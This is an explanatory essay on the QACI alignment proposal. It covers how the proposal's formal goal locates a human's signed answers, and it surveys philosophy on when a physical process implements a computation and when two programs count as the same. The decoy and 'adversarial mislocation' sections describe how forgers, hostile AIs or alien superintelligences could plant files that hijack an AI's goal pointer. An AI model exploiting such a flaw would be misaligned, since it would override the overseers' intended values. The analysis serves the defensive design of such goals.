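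The hash also has to be hard to calculate. If f could calculate it, f could take the bare word "yes" from anywhere in the world and add the signature itself. Leake and Persson therefore want a hash that takes more time than the correct versions of f and g have, and that the AI can't calculate at all. They suggest using a hash that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to an ordinary computer. But the formula doesn't impose a time limit, so if a false f took 2^30 times as long as the true one because it had to calculate the hash, it could make up the loss with a description only 15 bits shorter. Leake and Persson hope to find a more formal way to check that f and g aren't calculating the hash.

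### A decoy ten bits shorter

Suppose Ada saves a signed "no" one week after she sees question 1,001. Somebody else later saves a signed "yes" on a computer that is easier to describe, perhaps because it stands alone on the Moon. The pair of programs that finds the "yes" has a description ten bits shorter than the pair that finds Ada's "no". If everything else is equal, including the time, the ratio of their weights is

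weight("yes") / weight("no") = (2^10)² = 1,048,576.

The preference for early states reduces this ratio. In the suggested model of physics, the mass of a state t steps after the starting point is proportional to 1/(t + 1)². For an answer, the starting point is the moment the new question appears in the file. If every week contains the same number of steps, a decoy that appears after T weeks has about 2^20 / T² times the weight of Ada's answer.

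| When the decoy appears | Weight of decoy : weight of Ada's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,048,576 : 1 |
| 10 weeks | 10,486 : 1 |
| 1 year | 388 : 1 |
| 10 years | 3.9 : 1 |
| 1,024 weeks, or just under 20 years | 1 : 1 |
| 40 years | 1 : 4.1 |

Each further bit that the decoy saves doubles how late it can appear and still match Ada. At 20 bits, it could appear 20,000 years later. Ada could shorten this window by answering faster. If she took a day instead of a week, the ten-bit decoy would have to appear within 1,024 days to win, but she would also have less time to think.

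A steeper preference would work better. If the mass halved every week, a decoy appearing after a year would lose a factor of 2^51 and would need to be about 26 bits shorter to compensate. Leake rejects exponential decline as a general rule because it would make every state late in a universe's history, including ours, exponentially unlikely, which Leake treats as close to saying that such states don't exist. The choice of a square over some other power is admittedly arbitrary. A designer could perhaps use a steeper rule just for the answer, though it wouldn't help against a decoy that appears during Ada's week.

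### Does choosing the earliest state stop it?

The formula also has an absolute version of the preference. For each pair (f, g), it keeps only the earliest states in which f finds the file. Leake and Persson included this rule to prevent attackers from creating their own files and having f find those instead.

The rule works when the same pair of programs finds both an original and a later copy. But a decoy with a shorter description has its own pair. If that pair searches for the computer on the Moon, it finds nothing during Ada's week, because the computer isn't there yet. The earliest state in which it finds anything contains the decoy, so the rule keeps the decoy. A forger doesn't need an unusual encoding to make a different pair, since a different address on the same kind of disk is enough.

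The rule of picking the earliest match is even less effective at excluding false answers, because the definition searches separately for each possible answer and never compares a signed "no" with a signed "yes". Suppose somebody overwrites Ada's answer file one hour after she saves it. The same pair of programs reads both versions, but the rule picks the earliest "no" in one search and the earliest "yes" in the other, so it keeps both. As a week has 168 hours, the false answer gets (168/169)² of the true answer's weight, or almost 99%.

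It is more useful for the question file, where every copy has to contain the same bits. The second observation also helps, because an attacker who plants a copy of the question file after the AI has started must plant a copy of the second observation later still. Suppose the real question file appears one week after the first observation and the real second observation appears after two weeks, while the attacker plants both copies after ten years. If the false question file is ten bits easier to find than the real one and the false observation is no easier to find, Ada's location outweighs the attacker's by about 17,000 to 1. The attacker could close this gap by saving another seven bits, so the second observation makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

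Filling the future with copies helps an attacker less when each location's weight is squared. Under the usual weighting, a trillion decoys that each take 30 more bits to describe than the true location would together outweigh it. With squared weights, they have only about a millionth of its weight. An attacker does better by looking for one location with an especially short description, though an attacker who controls a whole galaxy can try many locations.

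### Garbled locations and planted ones

Leake distinguishes two ways the definition could locate the wrong thing. In a naive mislocation, a pair of programs passes the tests by chance, but inserting a question produces garbage. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent has arranged the world so that the search will find the agent's files.

Garbage may do little harm, because most of it won't parse as the right kind of mathematical expression and the definition ignores anything that doesn't. The definition averages the remaining scoring functions. Suppose Ada's functions have only 1% of the weight and score action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.2. If the other 99% is garbage that averages 0.5 for both actions, A gets 0.504 and B gets 0.497, so A still scores higher. This depends on the garbage scoring both actions almost equally, because B would score higher overall if the garbage rated it more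 than about 0.007 above A on average.

An attacker's files favor one option. If 2% of the weight comes from an agent who scores B at 1 and A at 0, and noise makes up another 97%, then B gets 0.507 and A gets 0.494, so the attacker overrules Ada.

An earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, lists both dangers. It limits each score to a fixed range, so that enormous garbage values can't decide the outcome, and suggests asking Ada to compare pairs of actions in both orders so that more of the noise cancels out. To guard against future attackers, it proposes strongly favouring deliberations that happened before the AI existed.

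Leake expects adversarial mislocations to come mostly from hostile AIs on Earth, possibly including ones that result from QACI, and from alien superintelligences. Leake hopes that the people inside the deliberation will find a decision theory that lets them stop worrying about these agents. Another idea is to replace the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which might make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten the others. Both ideas would leave decoys with some of the weight and are meant to limit what the decoys can do with it, so they might improve the outcome but wouldn't make the definition refer to Ada alone.

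Leake also asks whether quantum mechanics could help forgers. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Aliens who have never heard of Ada could fill their disks with quantum random bits, and in some branch a disk would contain her exact question file. That branch would have a tiny weight, about 2^(−n) for a file of n bits. But if Ada's own file came from a quantum random generator, the branch that contains it would have just as little weight, and making the file longer wouldn't help. The observations might help, because a copy of Wikipedia turns up on Earth for ordinary reasons and on an alien disk only by luck. Leake would like someone who knows more physics to look into this.

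### Criticism and later work

*The formal goal is a pointer* responds to the objection that nobody could compute QACI either. It argues that the goal only has to point strongly to human values, because a sufficiently capable AI will build a good model of them anyway. This assumes that the pointer picks out the right people, and the ten-bit decoy is a problem for that assumption.

One commenter on Leake's dialogue objects that the plan puts so many constraints on the AI that it would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful. The commenter would prefer a system that starts working gradually and whose capabilities people can increase only as far as they need. This practical objection is serious, but it would apply even if the definition located Ada perfectly.

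When Orthogonal announced its founding, it called QACI its foremost agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake's forum profile still listed her as head of research there in March 2026, but no complete replacement for the 2023 formula seems to have appeared. Leake went on to look for a different prior, and in *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* she calls a malign prior "a strong crux" in designing such goals. The usual sources of hypotheses are Solomonoff induction, versions of it that penalize running time, and the implicit preferences of neural networks. QACI replaces the model of Ada with the real Ada, but it still relies on a simplicity prior to find her.

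## When a physical process carries out a given computation

QACI locates Ada's question and answer files using mappings from states of the world to strings of bits. A similar mapping could locate the deliberation itself, as a computation in a brain or a chip. A definition could point to a physical object, such as a server, and use whatever answer its computation produces. But the definition would also need a rule for deciding which computation the server is carrying out.

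The most obvious rule is the simple mapping account, under which a process carries out a computation if its physical states can be matched to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. The rule is clear and doesn't depend on anyone's opinions or purposes, but it counts far too many processes as carrying out a given computation.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Nearly everything is an open system, meaning that its surroundings can affect it.

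In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012), Sprevak restates the proof using a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A → B → A → B. Suppose the run lasts four minutes.

1. The rock looks still, but its atoms move, and radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. Putnam argues that these influences work like a clock, so the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice.
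2. Let r1 be the set of exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, and define r2, r3 and r4 in the same way for the other three. No exact state recurs, so the sets don't overlap.
3. Define physical state a as "r1 or r3" and physical state b as "r2 or r4".
4. Match a with A and b with B. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, just as the machine requires.

Other machines need only different groupings. For a run of a trillion steps, we divide the time into a trillion intervals. Grouping states with "or" is not necessarily illegitimate, since Sprevak points out that legitimate physical states work this way too. For example, many different arrangements of electrons count as the same "1" in a computer's memory.

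John Searle made a similar but less formal claim, that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an old word processor. A typical wall has more than 10^25 moving atoms, so Searle thought that some pattern among them must have the same structure as the program. He didn't specify the pattern, which is a reasonable objection to his argument but not to Putnam's, because Putnam's proof constructs one.

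The result does little harm to an indirect value definition that specifies a complete program for Ada and takes its answer from any object that runs it. Every rock qualifies, but the program determines the answer whichever object runs it. A definition that instead takes its answer from whatever computation Ada's brain carries out has no single answer, because on the simple mapping account her brain carries out a deliberation that ends in "no", another that ends in "yes", and a game of chess.

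Curtis-Trudel observes in *Computation in Context* that Putnam's argument uses almost no facts about the rock except that it has enough distinct states. If the argument were sound, knowing which program something implements would therefore predict nothing. A robot, for example, would implement every route-finding algorithm at once, including algorithms that lead in different directions.

### Chalmers's conditions

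In the best-known reply, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that Putnam matched the rock to only one run of the machine. But a machine also has rules for states it did not enter during that run. If its rules take C to D, then an object that implements it would have to enter D's counterpart if it were in C's. The transitions must also be reliable. In Sprevak's examples, one extra photon, or a Sun one centimetre further away, might have sent the rock through a different sequence of states.

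*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses multiplication as a simple example. An object is a multiplier only if it would also have given the right product for other numbers, so matching one physical event to 3 × 3 = 9 isn't enough.

Chalmers then showed that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. A wristwatch would supply both. Let [i, j] stand for clock state i with dial setting j. If the dial is actually at 1, we can match [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the run that occurs. If the run never reaches some machine state, we can match that state to [1, 2] and its successors to [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on, which describe what would have happened with the dial at 2. Every transition then holds reliably, including the ones that never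 occurred, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

People do take input, and Chalmers next requires the matching to hold for every input the object might have received. This excludes the rock, which does the same thing whatever the input, but it still lets in some strange cases. Suppose one machine always outputs zero, and another checks whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a list of its past inputs, the list is different after every series of inputs. Each version of the list can therefore stand for whatever state the prime-checker would have reached, so the first machine counts as implementing the prime-checker.

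His last condition concerns the parts of a combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of values, one for each part, much as a state of the brain is a list of what its neurons are doing. Each part must correspond to a separate physical region, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. With only 100 on/off parts there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and an object that isn't built to implement the automaton has no realistic chance of following the rules for all of them.

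Chalmers found a loophole in his own definition of implementation. If every part of a system stores a full copy of all the parts and the latest input, [a, b, c] with input I becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each part then holds enough information for somebody to match the system to any computation. But this system roughly triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times bigger. Chalmers thinks such systems shouldn't count as implementations, but admits that his definition includes them. He suggests also requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details for later work.

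Applied to Ada, the conditions give these results:

| Object | Matches one run | Matches for every input | Also matches part by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock | Yes | No | No |
| A film of every neuron during Ada's deliberation | Yes | No | No |
| Table (b) | Yes | No | No |
| A table with Ada's true answer to every series of questions, plus a dial | Yes | Yes | No |
| An emulation that keeps each neuron at a fixed place in memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
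| An emulation that moves its data around in memory | Yes | Yes | Not as Chalmers states it |

The film shows the right states in the right order and ends in "no". But if somebody alters a neuron in frame 5,000, frame 5,001 stays the same, whereas the same change in Ada's brain would have affected later states. Chalmers makes much the same point about a videotape of his own life.

Table (b) fails because it answers "yes" to question 1,001 and every later question. A complete table would give all of Ada's answers, and Chalmers concedes that such a table may implement every automaton with the right behaviour if states don't need parts. Only the requirement that states have parts excludes the complete table.

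The last row is a problem for Chalmers, because ordinary computers move data around. He suggests a two-stage definition in which the server implements a complicated automaton with fixed parts, and that automaton stands in some mathematical relation to Ada's. The second stage then depends on when two abstract computations are the same.

### Objections to Chalmers

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. Bishop takes it to show that no functional account could explain feelings or visual experiences.

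Chalmers credits Tim Maudlin with a related puzzle about whether a machine's experience can depend on things that never happen. Suppose somebody blocks a part of the machine that sits idle throughout a run. Everything that happens in the run stays the same, but some statements about what the machine would have done become false. Maudlin doubted that blocking the part could remove an experience.

This seems less of a problem for an indirect value definition, which is meant to find out what Ada would say to a question nobody has asked her. An object that only matches her past states provides no information about question 1,001. The problem returns once somebody has asked an emulation the question and received an answer. If a technician had first deleted the code for an argument the emulation never considered, it would still have gone through the same steps and answered "no". On Chalmers's conditions,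 the edited program no longer implements all of Ada's automaton, but it is hard to see why anyone should reject its answer.

Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2009 that the conditions exclude too little. Sprevak reports that Godfrey-Smith reached a triviality result like Chalmers's own, with unrealized states and inputs included, from even weaker assumptions than a list of past inputs. Godfrey-Smith also argued that specifying the physical type of the inputs and outputs doesn't solve the problem. As Shagrir describes it in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, his remedy keeps the requirement of independent parts and adds that physical states grouped together must be physically similar. "r1 or r3" would then fail if the two sets have nothing in common except the minutes in which they occurred. Chalmers had avoided this route because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural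 states.

Sprevak's most important criticism is that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for implementing a computation. They aren't necessary, because signals at different radio frequencies can share the same space, and early computers stored many bits as pulses travelling through the same tube of mercury. To show that they aren't sufficient, he divides an object into adjoining regions. By Putnam's theorem each region implements any automaton, and the borders can serve as inputs and outputs between regions, so the whole object goes through the required lists of states. Sprevak says that extending this to unrealized states is "not hard", but he doesn't do it. The argument depends on that step, and Chalmers's calculation about the tripling system suggests that it would take very large resources.

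Anyone can also turn a list of parts into a single number. The list [2, 1, 3] becomes 2^2 × 3^1 × 5^3 = 1,500, and factoring that number recovers the list. So only the requirement that the parts be independent rules out fake computers. Sprevak thinks this requirement is fundamentally right, but that nobody has yet defined "independent" without excluding real computers or readmitting fake ones. He would explain independence in terms of what the parts represent.

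He also doubts that lists of parts can describe every kind of computation. A Turing machine keeps its rules separate from the data on its tape, and its head has to pass square 2 to get from square 1 to square 3. A list of parts has neither feature, so an object could satisfy the list and still not work like a Turing machine.

### Other restrictions on the mapping

Another approach accepts a mapping only if it is simple compared with the computation it is supposed to find. Manheim, in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, compares the rock to the integers. Anyone can match step 1 of a program to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on, but must first run the program to find out what its steps are. He says the same of a chess-playing waterfall discussed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, where the mapping does all the computing.

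One commenter replies that the popcorn behaves the same whether or not anyone writes down a mapping. Another thinks "refuting" is too strong, because the test rules out some mappings without defining computation, and Manheim partly agrees. He also claims that a mapping for arbitrary Turing machines would require solving the halting problem (telling which programs eventually stop). This seems irrelevant to Ada's case, because her deliberation is a single run that stops.

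Limiting a mapping's running time works better than limiting its length. A mapping from the rock to Ada's deliberation could be a short program instead of an enormous list. The program would work out which interval the rock is in, run Ada's program for that many steps, and report the result. It would be barely longer than Ada's program, so a generous limit on length would allow it. But decoding the rock's trillionth state this way takes about a trillion steps, while reading a server's memory takes no longer at the end of the run than at the beginning.

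Matthias Scheutz would restrict the grouping of states instead. As Shagrir explains, Scheutz starts from a physical theory that already sorts states into types, such as circuit theory. He then allows only automata that are no more complex than the one that describes the system's whole causal structure in that theory's terms. "r1 or r3" isn't a type in circuit theory. Without such a limit, very small systems can count as carrying out very large computations. In 1990, Christopher Moore showed how to embed a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, in the motion of one particle bouncing between mirrors. The binary digits of the particle's position encode the data.

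According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Gualtiero Piccinini objects that arbitrary mappings make it too easy to attribute computations to things. On his mechanistic account, which computation a device performs can depend on the task it is part of, including how the device connects to a keyboard and a screen, or to sense organs and muscles, and a rock has no such task. Curtis-Trudel classes a later proposal, by Neal Anderson and Piccinini (2024), with the accounts that restrict the mapping by information.

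*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses information, measured as description length. A system's second output doesn't count as independent if describing it takes very few extra bits once the first is known. Relabelling the motions of a wall produces no independent outputs in response to different inputs, so the wall scores about zero.

Other recent work develops Chalmers's idea that an implementation must respond correctly to changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the physical system L and the abstract computation H as causal models, in which an experimenter can override any part. L implements H if there is a translation τ of states and a matching translation ω of interventions such that, for every permitted intervention i,

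τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i).

For example, suppose a circuit has four inputs and three gates. Gate B1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal, gate B2 does the same for the last two, and gate C outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. With every input at 0, all three gates output 1. If we force B2 to 0, C changes to 0, and the part of the physical device that corresponds to C must change with it. The film of Ada's neurons fails this test. Geiger and colleagues still have to decide which translations to permit, because redividing a system into new variables gives another exact match.

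*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) applies a similar test to a rock whose states somebody has mapped onto those of a mind, and finds that the rock doesn't respond to interventions as the mind would. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) also requires robust groups of states and a physical means of writing data in and reading it out. On this account, a thrown rock doesn't compute its own path, although moving bodies can compute if their collisions are arranged to act as logical operations.

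Not everyone thinks the right restriction exists. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) maintains that computation is a description that depends on an observer, and that being describable as a computation is not by itself a reason to think something is conscious. This matters less for Ada's purposes than it might seem, because someone writing a value definition could accept that computation depends on an observer and then write one observer's conventions into the definition.

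### One device, two computations

An author may have to do that, because one kind of ambiguity remains even with all these restrictions. For example, an electronic device might have two inputs and one output. The output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 volts means 1 | If 5 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
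| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is the logical operation AND, and the fourth is OR. The device works reliably for every input and has separate parts, and neither mapping is complicated. Calling the higher voltage 1 is only a convention, and Curtis-Trudel notes that some early electronic computers did the opposite.

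In Shagrir's version, 1 always stands for higher voltages than 0 does. His device distinguishes low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5) voltages. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and anything else gives a middle output. The device computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if middle voltages do too.

Another of his devices computes AND under both conventions but can still be in two different logical states at once. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if either input is low, and in the middle otherwise. When both inputs are 3 volts, the output is about 3 volts. The device has then computed 0 AND 0 = 0 if 5 volts or more counts as 1, and 1 AND 1 = 1 if 2.5 volts or more counts as 1.

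Shagrir argues that somebody could connect such devices to build a machine that implements two complex automata at once, or the same automaton in two different states. He admits that he has no proof, and three voltage levels are not enough for this. For example, a three-level device cannot compute NOT under both conventions. If 1 starts at 5 volts, a middle input means 0 and the output has to be high, but if 1 starts at 2.5 volts, the same input means 1 and the output has to be low. Four levels are enough if one convention counts the top two as 1 and the other counts the middle two. Each level then stands for a different pair of digits, one for each convention, so any pair of logical operations can run on the same wires.

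Somebody could therefore build a machine that carries out Ada's deliberation under one convention and a different deliberation under the other, with every transition reliable and every part in its own place. Restrictions like Scheutz's don't exclude this. The machine has a more complex description that covers all four levels, but both simpler descriptions follow from it. Connecting the output to a motor doesn't in general settle which deliberation the machine carries out either, because, as Shagrir says of his three-level devices, somebody could count as "moving" either large movements alone or both large and small ones.

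Chalmers accepts that one object can implement several automata, as when a computer runs two programs. He says that if both are minds, we should expect two minds. This may be acceptable in a theory of mind, but a value definition needs one answer.

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that the ambiguity is a general fact of statistical mechanics, the part of physics that relates the exact states of particles to large-scale properties such as temperature. At any moment, a system's exact state belongs to infinitely many sets, each made up of states that share some property. A computation requires a physical process and a choice of which sets represent 0 and which represent 1. The same series of eight states can be read as 10101010 or 11110000, and nothing in the system determines which reading is right.

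Hemmo and Shenker argue that a computer's surroundings don't by themselves settle which computation it carries out. A screen or a voltmeter responds to some of the computer's properties and not others, but the measuring device has many properties too. One of them might be linked to the computer by electromagnetism and another by gravity, and each link picks out a different computation. Adding another device to choose between the links raises the same problem. Hemmo and Shenker think the regress stops only when some physical property of an observer's brain is identical with the observer's experience.

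That conclusion matters for people who want physics alone to determine which computation is a mind. Someone writing a definition has an easier task, because they can fix the labels themselves. Curtis-Trudel borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that a pile of playing cards has no number until somebody says whether to count cards or packs. The same pile can be 52 cards or one pack, and nobody concludes that counting is meaningless. Similarly, once the labels are fixed, whether a device computes AND is an ordinary factual question.

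### Reading "yes" or "no" from the same process

The definition therefore has to include the readout, and Ada's record cannot determine it. The record does exclude the crudest alternative, reading every high voltage as "no", because that would get her 1,000 known answers wrong. But suppose that all 1,000 answers came out of the server at either 1 volt or 7 volts, with 7 meaning "yes". A rule that counts anything above 2.5 volts as "yes" and a rule that sets the threshold at 5 volts agree on all 1,000. If answer 1,001 comes out at 3 volts, it is "yes" under the first rule and "no" under the second. The two rules are about equally simple, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't help much in choosing between them.

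Engineers avoid this trouble by leaving some values unlabeled. Curtis-Trudel describes circuits in which voltages near 0 count as low, voltages near 2 or 3 volts count as high, and anything else has no label. An author could do the same, so that 3 volts would be a malfunction instead of an answer. The author would also have to specify which quantity to measure, and where and when to measure it, since the server's temperature might encode something quite different.

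In candidate (c), the simulation's operator changes Ada's "no" to "yes". The computer implements both her deliberation and the larger computation that contains her and the operator. Both computations satisfy every condition that Chalmers proposed, so those conditions can't determine which answer to read, even with a perfect voltmeter reading.

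## When two computations count as the same deliberation

Once an author has fixed the labels and the readout, which program a server runs is a factual question. The author still has to decide which programs count as Ada's deliberation. The hard case is program (e), which gives the same answers as the faithful emulation (a) but reaches them by different steps.

### Five criteria

The five criteria below run roughly from weak to strong. Programs that add up numbers are enough to illustrate them.

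- Same output on the one input that matters. The programs n + 3 and 2n both return 6 when n is 3. They disagree for every other n.
- Input-output equivalence. One program adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 when n is 100, and they agree for every other n too.
- Bisimulation, which requires each program to match the other's every step. Two programs print the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and one works in decimal while the other works in binary. The formula n(n + 1)/2 can't match them, because it goes straight to the final total.
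- Same algorithm. A Python program and a C program both keep a running total and add the next number to it. A program that reads 1, 3, 6, 10 from a stored list prints the same totals by a different method.
- Same causal structure under intervention. If somebody changes the total from 6 to 16 after the third step, a program that really adds prints 20 next. The program with the stored list still prints 10.

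The next table applies these criteria to Ada's candidates, with (a) as the standard. It counts whatever leaves the simulated world as the output of (c).

| Criterion | Candidates it admits |
|---|---|
| Same output on question 1,001 | (a), (e), and (d) if it happens to say "no" |
| Input-output equivalence | (a) and (e) |
| Bisimulation, if only questions and answers count as steps | (a) and (e) |
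| Bisimulation, if internal steps count too | (a) |
| Same algorithm | (a), and (e) only on a loose reading of "algorithm" |
| Same causal structure under intervention | (a), and (e) if a permitted translation matches its parts to Ada's |

Table (b) fails every test because it outputs "yes". The statistical imitation (d) would pass the test of input-output equivalence only if it predicted Ada perfectly, and then it would be an example of (e). Candidate (c) fails because of the operator. Changing Ada's conclusion in the simulation from "no" to "yes" would not affect the output, which would be "yes" either way. On its own, the emulated brain inside (c) would pass every test.

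### Block's machine

Input-output equivalence admits some strange programs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every string of characters that two people could type in that time and keep those that read as conversations in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that remark and types the next line. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that starts with everything typed so far and again types the next line.

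Block thought this machine could pass any test of conversation and still be no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Ada's complete table, with her true answer to every question, would work much the same way. If a question can have up to 100 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are about 5 × 10^147 questions, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The table would be larger still if her answers depended on earlier questions. Block accepted that nobody could build his machine, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

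A definition that selects the shortest program would not select the complete table, because the table takes 5 × 10^147 bits to write out, compared with the billion assumed for a stand-alone emulation. A program that works out each entry would specify the same table in far fewer bits, but a program that works out Ada's answers is (a), or something like (e).

Someone who wants only Ada's verdict has no reason to reject the complete table, since its entry for question 1,001 is "no", the answer she would reach. But whoever filled in that entry needed a way to find out what she would conclude, and the obvious way is to run (a). A table of good guesses might also have "no" in that row, so the reason to trust the complete table is the process that produced it.

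Some people might even prefer the table. If an AI decided to run the definition, (a) might create a mind that lives through centuries of lonely thought, while looking up a row creates nobody. (Filling in the table is another matter.)

### Testing whether two programs agree

Agreement on every input is easy to define, but no general test for it exists. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property. Giving the same answers as (a) is one such property.

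The proof for Ada's case is short. Take any program P, and write a program Q that responds to a question in two stages.

1. Run P and throw away the result.
2. Run (a) on the question and return its answer.

Q gives all of Ada's answers if P stops and no answers if P runs forever. A test that could always determine whether Q is equivalent to (a) would therefore also determine whether P stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every P. The weakest criterion has no general test either, because Q outputs "no" for question 1,001 only if P stops.

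Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can often prove that two particular programs agree, as with the two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to n. If question length and running time are limited, a general method exists in principle, because somebody could try all 5 × 10^147 questions on both programs. A definition also doesn't require anyone to carry out a test. Christiano's selection rule already refers to a search that nobody could finish, and "equivalent to (a)" means the same thing whether or not anyone can check it. The theorem is a problem for an engineer who wants to replace (a) with a faster program and needs to know that the answer will stay the same.

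### Matching the steps

The computer scientists David Park and Robin Milner developed bisimulation around 1980 to compare systems that interact with their surroundings. Each system has states, and labelled steps lead from one state to another. A relation R between the states of the two systems is a bisimulation if, whenever it links a state s to a state t,

- for every step from s to some s′, there is a step with the same label from t to some t′, and R links s′ to t′
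- the same holds with the two systems exchanged.

Two systems count as bisimilar if some such relation links their starting states.

Comparing states can distinguish systems that have the same possible outputs. Suppose one machine receives a question and can still answer either "yes" or "no" afterwards. Another picks one of these answers at random while receiving the question. Both machines can produce either answer, but the second has no state that matches the first machine's state just after the question, because by then the second machine's answer is fixed.

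Ada's emulation presumably involves no such choices, since a program without random numbers always does the same thing in the same circumstances. If questions and answers are the only labelled steps, bisimulation adds nothing for such programs, because any two that give the same answers to every series of questions are bisimilar. The complete table would pass too, as long as it takes earlier questions into account. To exclude the table, an author would have to label some internal steps, such as "Ada thinks of an objection", and would then have to say which events in a brain are steps of the deliberation and which are just how this brain happens to work. If every firing of a neuron counts, an emulation that updates the neurons in a different order fails, although hardly anyone would deny that it is Ada reflecting.

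An author might try to avoid this by requiring the same algorithm. An algorithm is meant to be more abstract than a program, so the same algorithm can be written in Python or C. The natural way to make this precise is to sort programs into groups and call each group an algorithm. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that no equivalence relation sorts programs correctly.

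An old method for finding the largest number that divides two others shows why the sorting is difficult. Euclid's method for 1,071 and 462 keeps replacing the larger number with the remainder after division:

1,071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 with no remainder.

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is 21, in three divisions. Another version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes eleven subtractions for this pair. A historian may call these two versions of one algorithm, since division is repeated subtraction. A programmer waiting for the result may call them different algorithms, because a million and 1 take one division or 999,999 subtractions.

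An equivalence relation also has to be transitive, so if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z. Suppose an engineer turns (a) into (e) through 10,000 small changes, each replacing one subroutine with another that returns the same results. If no single change makes a new algorithm, then (a) and (e) are the same algorithm. Anyone who disagrees has to say which change made a new one. If the purpose is only to get Ada's answer, the engineer doesn't need to identify that change, because all 10,000 changes preserved the answer.

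### Changing the parts

Causal abstraction lets the author choose which parts of the deliberation matter and then check whether a program contains them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory to establish when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Researchers can see every number in it, but the numbers are hard to understand. The paper places this kind of account at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the lowest-level details and a description of only the inputs and outputs.

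Their causal models consist of variables that an experimenter can override, as in the test with the three-gate circuit. Three operations turn a detailed model into a simpler one: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For Ada, this could mean ignoring her blood flow, treating a million neurons as one variable called "her view on whether everyone in this population is very happy", and sorting their firing patterns into "yes" and "no". The simpler model is a constructive abstraction if it still accurately describes what the detailed one does, including under interventions.

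An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had with a different input. Suppose that when Ada is asked "Would population X be better than population Y?", she always says "yes" only if X contains more total happiness than Y and everyone in X is very happy.

| Question | More happiness in total? | Everyone very happy? | Ada's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | yes | yes | yes |
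| 800 | no | yes | no |
| 900 | no | no | no |
| 1,001 | yes | no | no |

If we run (a) on question 1,001 but give the variable "everyone very happy" its value from question 800, both conditions hold. The program should then output "yes", although it normally outputs "no" for both questions. The complete table can't reproduce this in any obvious way, because its only intermediate value is the number of the row it is about to read. Changing that number from 1,001 to 800 still gives "no".

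The result also depends on how detailed a model the author chooses. Geiger and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as the case where the simple model has only two variables, one causing the other. If those variables are the question and the answer, causal abstraction requires little more than input-output equivalence, so the complete table passes.

### Mapping a network onto any algorithm

A neural network often spreads one idea over many overlapping units, so researchers usually translate its internal state into new variables before they intervene. They change one variable, translate the state back and let the network continue. The translation has to be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be simple.

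*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation between them. Two of these assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs lead to different internal states and that the internal states can lead to every output.

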